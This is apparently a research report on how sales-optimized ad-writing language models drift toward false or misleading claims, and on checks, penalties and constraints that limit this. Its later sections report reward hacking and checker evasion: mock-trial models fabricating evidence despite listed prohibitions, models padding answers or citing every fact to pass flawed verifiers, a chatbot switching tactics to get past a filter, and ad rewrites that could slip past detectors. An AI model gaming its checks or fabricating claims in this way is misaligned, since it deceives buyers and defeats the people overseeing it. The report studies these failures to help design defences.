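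Hiding a charge doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy tickets, but more dropped out when they saw the total, and the two effects canceled out.

### When the seller doesn't pay for the damage

Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm cheated them and that the firm can't return to the industry under a new name. Many online sellers can easily return under a new name, because new ad accounts cost little to open. A seller that plans to close next month has no future sales to protect, even if it can't change its name.

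A seller that keeps its name still doesn't bear the full cost of the distrust it causes, because people misled by its ads may also stop clicking on other companies' ads. Suppose a false ad earns its seller an extra $100 and costs advertisers on the platform $300 in lost sales, spread evenly over 1,000 advertisers, including the seller. The seller's share of that loss is 30 cents.

The platform has a stronger reason to care, because it loses revenue when people ignore its ads. Google has studied this problem, which it calls ads blindness, for years. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method in which one group of users sees a changed version of Google's search ads for about three months while another sees the normal version. Google then shows both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they click must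 come from what they learned during those three months.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people became less inclined to click on ads after seeing poor ones and more inclined after seeing good ones, as judged by the ads' relevance and the quality of their landing pages. In 2011, Google changed its auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

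These studies show that a platform can profit by giving up some clicks in the short term. Google measured relevance and page quality rather than truth, so the studies don't show that a platform will remove false ads.

In a later experiment at another search engine, by contrast, users on the whole preferred the version with more ads, according to Sahni and Zhang's *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (2020). For two months in 2017, the company showed fewer prominent ads to half of about three million American users. But only ads above a quality threshold qualified for the prominent positions, according to Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*. The result is therefore compatible with Google's, since users may welcome more ads if the ads are good.

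Newer long-run experiments are scarce, and few if any published experiments appear to have randomly assigned people to true or false ads for one product and then followed their purchases for a year. *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, a registered trial due to run from May 2025 to May 2027, changes the kind of advertising people see in their own browsers for three months. The researchers don't create or place any ads, so they can't compare a true and a false version of the same ad.

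### Training on lifetime value

An ad system could instead optimize for customer lifetime value, the total profit a seller expects from a customer, including repeat purchases. In the coffee example, the system would then record a 31% loss from the deceptive ad instead of a 20% gain, and would reject it.

But lifetime value takes a long time to measure. Google reviews its generated search-ad text at least every 48 hours, so if customers reorder every three months, about 45 rounds of review would pass before the first repeat sales. Each of Google's long-term studies also took about three months and supplied only one data point for its models, while Meta trained AdLlama's reward model on millions of pairs of ads.

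A deceptive ad's effect on repeat business can also be hard to detect. A seller who wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the repeat rate from 10% to 9% needs about 13,500 buyers from each version of an ad. If 2% of people who click buy, that takes about 675,000 clicks per version. A large retailer could run this test on a few ads, but a small shop couldn't run it at all.

The seller then has to connect each later purchase with the ad that first brought the customer in. StubHub could not track later purchases by people who never logged in, and a visitor who switched from a phone to a laptop could land in the other test group. Comparing only buyers is also misleading, because a deceptive ad changes who buys. A fair comparison uses the average later profit per person who saw each version, including those who bought nothing.

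A platform can avoid the wait by predicting long-term value from early signals. Hohnhold and colleagues built models that use short-term measures of ad quality to predict how users' willingness to click will change, and Google used these models to set goals for its ad system. The models worked for a fairly wide range of changes to the ads, but the effects of changes to page design were much harder to predict. The effects of new kinds of ad text could be just as hard to predict, and an optimizer would tend to select texts whose value the model overestimates.

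An early signal can also favor deception that takes longer to discover. If the system counts refunds within 30 days, a false claim about battery life may do poorly, but a false claim of "clinically proven" will do well because few buyers will disprove it in a month. YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time had a similar weakness, since a false story can hold people's attention as well as a true one.

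Even a perfect measure of lifetime value would reward some harmful designs. Suppose 20% of subscribers to the Nightjar's $5 sound library cancel after each monthly payment, so the average subscriber pays $25 in total. If the maker hides the cancel button and the cancellation rate halves, the average rises to $50. Lifetime value doesn't distinguish subscribers who can't find the cancel button from those who are happy to stay. To tell them apart, the maker would need other information, such as how many subscribers still use the library.

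A more practical approach is to choose ads using an early signal but show a random group of customers only plain, accurate ads for a year. If an optimized ad does better than the plain ads on the early signal but its customers turn out to be worth less than those in the plain group, the seller knows the signal is wrong. This would detect false claims that drive customers away, but not those that buyers never discover.

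### Which claims repeat business can restrain

Repeat business discourages only the false claims that buyers can check. A buyer can count the Nightjar's built-in sounds on the first night, so a maker that hopes to sell that buyer a second one has good reason to state the number correctly. The buyer can't check whether a clinical trial took place, so the same maker could still lie about the trial.

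| Claim | When buyers find out | Likely restraint from repeat business |
|---|---|---|
| A coffee's flavor, from a shop people order from monthly | At the first cup | Strong, if the shop earns a good margin |
| Fresh snow at a ski resort | The same day | Partial, and stronger when skiers share reports |
| A mattress's durability | After several years | Weak, unless reviews or a long guarantee add to it |
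| A cereal's effect on attentiveness | Probably never | None, and repeat sales increase the gain |
| Anything sold by a shop that will soon change its name | Often after the shop has gone | None |

When customers rarely buy again, a guarantee can still give a seller reason to avoid faults, but only those that buyers notice. Emma's 200-night returns policy gave the company a reason to sell comfortable mattresses, but much less reason to show honest countdown timers, because a customer who likes the mattress may never learn that the deadline was false.

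Repeat business is most likely to make deceptive advertising unprofitable for established sellers of things that people buy often and can judge quickly. Even these sellers need to connect their ad system to later sales. A coffee shop that asks a platform for as many first-time buyers as possible may end up with misleading ads that lose it regular customers, even though it never decided to mislead anyone.

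## Limiting false claims with checks, penalties and constraints

Few buyers will find out whether the Nightjar went through a clinical trial, so its maker can gain clicks, first purchases and repeat business from a false "clinically proven" claim. To stop such claims, a platform has to check directly whether ads are true. It can then discard the ads that fail, lower their reward during training, train the model to increase sales while limiting how many ads fail, or restrict the model to verified facts.

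All four methods can reduce the false claims that a platform knows how to detect, but they are much less effective against other false claims. Training a model to increase sales can also shift its output toward false claims that the platform misses.

### How a claim check works

A claim check tests each factual statement in an ad against evidence. A language model picks out the statements that could be true or false. The software searches for evidence about each one in a product database or through a search engine, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the statement.

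A Nightjar ad might read "Six built-in sounds. Clinically proven. The coziest nights on Earth." A checker would pass the first claim because the product page lists six sounds. It would reject the second unless the maker has supplied a trial. It should skip the third, which is puffery, because no evidence could prove or disprove it.

Checking generated text for false claims used to be too slow to do during training. A checker called VeriScore took about two minutes per text. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cut this to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel. The faster version used 32 high-end chips, so checking every draft of every ad would still be expensive.

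A successful sale doesn't show that the sales talk was accurate. In an example from *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a language model serving a candy shop's customer described some licorice as "slightly crunchy", although the catalog called it chewy. The customer chose a different licorice and the final order was correct, so only the check against the catalog revealed the error.

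The checker also needs a standard for how exact each statement must be. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which covers persuasive home listings, requires the number of bathrooms to be exact but allows an approximate address. An ad for the Nightjar would have to state the exact price but could approximate the weight.

Implications are harder to check. If a clinic tested the Nightjar and found no benefit, the line "Tested in a sleep clinic" is true, but most readers will assume the test went well. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that checkers based on formal logic can pass such text because they accept any claim that follows from true premises and don't test the further conclusions people typically draw from it.

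A checker that tests only the claims in an ad can't catch what the ad omits. To catch a missing monthly fee, the checker has to start from a list of facts that buyers need, such as every charge, and look for each one in the ad. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) takes a similar approach to misleading news previews, using the full article as the reference. A landing page can be the reference for an ad only if it mentions the fee. Someone must also decide which facts matter enough to require, since a short ad can't include them all.

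### Filtering finished ads

A filter leaves the ad-writing model unchanged. The model writes, the checker tests, and the platform shows only the ads that pass.

In the earlier example, optimization multiplied the odds of a false text by 20 and raised the false share from 2% to 29%. A checker that removes half of the false texts and none of the true ones leaves 14.5 false texts for every 71 true ones, so about 17% of the ads people see are false. That is still more than eight times the share before optimization. If the checker also rejects 10% of the true texts, the false share is 18.5%.

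### Penalizing false claims during training

The platform can instead subtract something from the reward each time the checker flags an ad:

reward = predicted sales − P × (1 if the checker flags the ad, otherwise 0).

The model then learns to avoid what the checker flags, so fewer drafts are discarded. How well this works depends on why the checker misses false claims.

If a checker misses half of all false ads at random, every false ad still has a 50% chance of receiving a penalty P, which lowers its average reward by P/2. A large enough P makes false ads earn less on average than truthful ones. But if the checker catches every invented number and misses every misleading implication, the model receives no penalty for the implications, however large P is.

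The table applies both cases to the earlier example, with δ/β at 3 (a factor of 20).

| Use of the checker | False ads if it misses half at random | False ads if it always misses the same half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| Filter finished ads | 17% | 17% |
| Penalty of 6β for each flagged ad | 2% | 17% |
| Limit of 1% on flagged ads | 2% | 18% |

A filter with consistent blind spots becomes less useful with each round of training. If developers train the next version of the model on the ads that passed the filter, and the optimization pressure stays the same, about 80% of that version's ads will be false. The filter will catch none of them, because the only false claims that survived the first round were the kinds it misses.

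### Setting a limit on violations

With a penalty, the designer chooses a price for each violation and accepts whatever number results. With a constraint, the designer chooses the number:

maximize (average sales reward − β × KL), subject to (share of ads with a violation) ≤ ε.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the limit in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

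average sales reward − β × KL − λ × (share of ads with a violation − ε).

Training alternates between improving the model's score at the current λ and measuring the violation rate. After each measurement, the system raises λ if the rate is above ε and lowers it, though never below zero, if the rate is below ε. For any fixed λ this is the penalty method with P equal to λ, so the only difference is that the system adjusts the penalty automatically.

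A constrained system can adjust the penalty λ when the market changes. With a perfect checker, a starting rate of 2% false ads and δ/β of 3, holding false ads to 1% requires a λ of about 3.7β. If the model then finds a false claim that sells better, raising δ/β to 4, a fixed penalty of 3.7β would let the false share rise to 2.7%. The constrained system would raise λ to 4.7β and keep the share at 1%.

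A limit applies to an average, so a platform could meet a 1% limit while half of the ads it shows to grieving people are false, if those people are 2% of its audience. A limit also applies only to violations the checker detects. In the last row of the table, the platform's figures would show 1% when the true share is 18%.

### Restricting ads to verified facts

The strictest method stops the model from stating anything outside an approved list. Software can fill fixed sentences with values from a database, as in "[Product] has [number] built-in sounds." Such a system can't invent facts, though it can still omit them, and its ads may be dull.

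Most current systems are less strict. They give the model a list of facts, let it write freely and then check the result. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online shop that generates ad copy from live product data, then checks it with fixed rules and a language model. The paper reports significant gains in clicks and sales, so a seller can keep to product data without losing customers. Live data also helps keep claims that expire up to date.

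Telling a model to use only the supplied facts, as Chen and colleagues told Alibaba's title writer, doesn't ensure that it will. Later training can also make a model less likely to keep to the facts. The model in *Beyond Surface Alignment* tended to copy a home's details accurately from the supplied list, but it seemed to lose that tendency after fine-tuning on listings by human agents, who wrote things like "nearly 2,000 (1,828)" square feet.

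The facts on the list also have to be true, because later checks will approve any claim that matches a false entry. Before accepting "clinically proven", a platform could ask for the trial report. Reviewing it would take staff time, but one review would cover every ad that uses the claim.

### Baidu's RELATE

*RELATE* describes a system that writes search ads at Baidu and combines several of these methods. The system optimizes the click-through conversion rate (CTCVR), the number of conversions that follow a click divided by the number of times the platform showed the ad.

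The paper first defines the task as maximizing CTCVR while keeping quality and diversity above minimum levels. Baidu's researchers considered this too hard to solve directly at scale, so they turned the minimums into rewards and combined them with predicted CTCVR in a single score. This makes the limits soft, so an ad that falls a little short on quality can still score well if its predicted CTCVR is high.

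The quality reward covers length, format, relevance, correctness and "risk control", which discourages exaggerated or misleading claims based on past violations and a judgment of the ad's meaning. Risk control includes a blacklist of words. When the model uses one, the penalty applies to that word rather than the whole ad, which makes it easier for the model to learn what went wrong. The diversity reward penalizes overused phrases.

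RELATE's ads passed Baidu's compliance screening 93.98% of the time. The rate was 73.00% for an older production model and 82.70% for a model that Baidu had fine-tuned on successful ads and combined with compliance rules applied after the ads were written. Compared with the older model in live tests, RELATE raised CTCVR by 9.19% and the fine-tuned model raised it by 5.25%. RELATE's CTCVR was therefore about 3.7% higher than the fine-tuned model's, and more of its ads passed screening.

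Baidu also trained versions with fewer rewards, which shows what each reward did. Semantic quality in this table combines relevance, correctness and risk control.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted CTCVR | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| CTCVR added | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.935 |
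| Same rewards, with penalties on specific words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Adding the CTCVR reward more than tripled predicted conversions and lowered the semantic quality score by a quarter. The versions with and without the reward both trained for 150 steps, so extra training alone can't explain the drop, as it could in El and Zou's sales experiment. After Microsoft's offline test, this is some of the better evidence that optimizing an ad writer for results makes its ads worse unless something prevents it. But the score could have fallen because the ads became less relevant, and the paper doesn't report how many contained false claims.

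Rewarding semantic quality raised it above its starting point but greatly reduced predicted conversions. The final system's predicted CTCVR was less than half that of the version trained without quality or diversity safeguards, though still 59% above that of the length-and-format version. Part of the lost 0.450% may not have been real, because a model trained hard to maximize predicted sales can find texts whose sales the predictor overestimates.

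The compliance figures come from Baidu's own screening system, so the rise from 73% to 94% shows that the model learned to satisfy Baidu's rules. Whether the ads also became more truthful depends on how well the screening detects false claims, and the paper reports no independent check of the ads that passed. Human judges compared 300 pairs of ads on how sensible and natural the text was overall, which does not test whether its claims were true. They preferred RELATE's ad to the fine-tuned model's in 49% of the pairs and rated 42% as ties.

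One published pair of ads is about short-sightedness in children. The older ad offered a method to try at home for 15 minutes a day to "help control the progression of myopia". RELATE's version drops that promise and describes proper eye care and individually fitted lenses, which seems more responsible. But its headline, "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction", pressures parents to act quickly, and a blacklist of exaggerated words is unlikely to catch that kind of pressure.

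### Remedies for a model that learned to fabricate

In the mock trials described earlier, Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop the prosecutor from inventing evidence. They counted how many of the 11 misaligned strategies appeared in each game.

They first gave the models guidance that defined 31 allowed strategies and 11 forbidden ones. Before any training on persuasion, this cut misaligned strategies by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. They also fine-tuned the models on 614 clean games, in which the prosecutor had used no forbidden strategy. Training on clean games played by GPT-5.4-mini cut misaligned strategies by 45.1% for the 4B model and 16.4% for the 8B model, while training on the models' own clean games cut them by 19.2% and 27.2%, respectively.

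These gains faded once the researchers rewarded the models for changing the juror's mind. The models quickly returned to forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes listed what was forbidden and then did it anyway. An advertiser who relies on a careful prompt or a model trained on honest examples can expect the same if the model is then rewarded for sales.

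A penalty worked better. Wei and colleagues trained models that also had the guidance for 200 steps, subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of misaligned strategy in a game.

| Model | Clean examples first | Cut in misaligned strategies | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | From GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% | 31.0% |
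| Qwen3-8B | From GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Without guidance or a penalty, training had raised persuasion by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, so keeping the models honest meant giving up much of that gain. The clean examples helped only when combined with the penalty, probably because they showed the models honest arguments that worked. The models' own clean games gave little lasting benefit. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern.

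The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, which include false information and misrepresentation. That is a problem for advertising, where false information is the main worry. The penalty's design may be part of the reason. It counted types of strategy, so a prosecutor that had invented one exhibit could invent five more without a further penalty. Inventing the first was also worthwhile if it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. A penalty for every fabricated claim might work better, though Wei and colleagues didn't test one.

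The model that applied the penalty also counted the violations afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from penalized models learning to commit violations it doesn't detect. The human review described earlier makes this somewhat less likely, since it covered games from penalized models and mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts.

For the last remedy, Wei and colleagues taught the prosecutor to recognize fabrications by adding training on real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and the model's own inventions. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabricated claims, yet used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty made the models use fewer such strategies without making them much better at spotting fabrications. A platform therefore can't assume that a model that passes a fact-checking test will write accurate ads.

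### Whether models learn to pass their checkers

The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained got around a filter by switching to a tactic that was harder to detect. This was an early sign of a problem that later experiments in other fields have measured more exactly.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a security rule had allowed or blocked an action. Software could identify exactly which facts had determined each decision, so the researchers always knew how accurate an explanation was. They then trained the model against checkers with known flaws.

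One flawed checker tested only whether the facts cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so a model can pass by citing every fact. After training with this checker, the average score it gave was 0.940, but true accuracy had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one case the model cited eight facts when only three mattered. Training with an exact checker raised accuracy to 0.871. Checkers with random errors made training less effective but did not lead the model to exploit them in this way, which is consistent with the difference between the two columns of the earlier table.

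Claim checks can fail in a similar way. Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model by rewarding it for the share of its statements that VeriScore could support. The share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Rewarding the number of supported facts as well raised the share to 74.5% but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early test, it answered a question about an immigration lawyer with one sentence about him and a long account of immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance largely solved the problem. VeriScore could then support 68.1% of the statements, and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time.

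An ad checker that scores the share of supported statements would invite the same trick. If an ad makes two statements and only "clinically proven" is unsupported, it scores 50%. Adding eight minor facts about the Nightjar's size, color and plug raises the score to 90% without removing the unsupported claim. It is safer to fail the whole ad for any unsupported claim that matters to the purchase, as Baidu's INTERACTOR does for unsupported features.

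A reward that adds up several scores can also favor a less accurate answer. *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG* (2026) describes a question-answering system for advertising whose reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, style, safety and valid links, so better style can make up for worse accuracy.

A checker that tests only part of a text does not reward a model for getting the rest right. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the checker tests only the last pair of digits in an answer, so an answer with only that pair correct earns the same reward as a fully correct one. An ad checker that tested the headline but not the small print would have the same defect.

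Better checkers help but may not be enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with checkers that graded answers against lists of criteria. Gains in weak checkers' scores did not carry over to a stronger panel of judges. Stronger checkers greatly reduced this exploitation, but answers still became more complete and less factually correct, because the criteria mostly rewarded answers for what they included. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes scoring each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so that a fixed template is less likely to work. This method can't help with something no criterion mentions, such as a monthly fee.

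### Rewriting rejected ads at Tencent

Evidence from real ads is thinner. The most detailed 2026 example is in *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Tencent system on about 11,000 examples to rewrite the speech and on-screen text of rejected video ads. The reward depends mainly on whether the rewritten ad passes the platform's violation detector. The model gets extra reward for changing few sentences and keeping the message, but only if the ad passes.

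On 1,000 new examples, 85.5% of the rewritten ads passed, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3 Flash with only a prompt. The rate varied by type of claim:

- 98.9% for superlatives, such as "No.1 education app"
- 96.6% for absolute claims, such as a cosmetic "essential for every woman"
- 93.6% for claims with numbers, such as 5,000 students who passed an exam
- 76.2% for misleading exaggeration, such as a cream that makes people "look 20 years younger instantly"

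The first three types often contain telltale words or figures. Exaggeration was the hardest to fix, perhaps because recognizing it requires some idea of what the product can do.

In a three-day live test, 86.5% of the system's rewrites passed, compared with 83.9% for a version without the reward training, and advertisers adopted 21% more of them. Keeping the advertiser's message lowered the pass rate. A version trained only to pass the detector reached 89.9% but changed about 11 sentences per ad instead of 7.5.

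The system helps honest advertisers who break a rule by accident, but it could also help dishonest ones get past the detector. The rewriting model receives the ad's text and the rule it broke, but no product data, so it can't check whether 5,000 students really passed. The judging instructions give full marks to rewrites that keep the marketing message and replace only forbidden terms with "compliant synonyms". To prepare training examples, another model analyzed failed and successful rewrites and explained how the successful ones had "cleverly avoided the violation point". If "look 20 years younger instantly" became "turn back the clock", the ad might pass and still mislead people.

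That rewrite is a made-up example, and many real rewrites may have removed the false claim altogether. Chen and colleagues don't report separately checking whether the ads that passed were true, but they acknowledge that they optimized the system against one moderation system and a fixed set of rules.

Benchmarks can also fail to separate forbidden words from false claims. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), which tests writing for online shops, groups superlatives, absolute claims, invented prices or discounts, and unsupported numerical promises in one category. A model could improve its score in that category by writing "great" instead of "best" while still inventing discounts.

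### Testing the checker itself

A platform can test its checkers for blind spots before training a model. Arunkumar and colleagues gave each checker pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew and measured how often it chose the worse one. A checker that looked only at the final decision did no better than chance, and the one that the model later exploited was wrong about 21% of the time. These error rates, combined with the direction of a checker's errors and a short trial run, predicted the kind of failure training would produce, but not its severity.

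To test a checker, the platform would write pairs of ads for the same product that differ only in one false claim, and run the checker on both. The platform should report results separately for invented numbers, false discounts, misleading implications and omissions, because a checker that catches 90% of false claims overall may miss every omission.

After training, the platform needs a different checker from the one used in training, along with human reviewers who can see the full product data. They should examine ads that passed, since any undetected false claims will be there. If reviewers find no false claims in a random sample of 300 such ads, the true rate is probably below 1%. Each retrained model needs a new sample, because its false claims may evade the checks in a different way.
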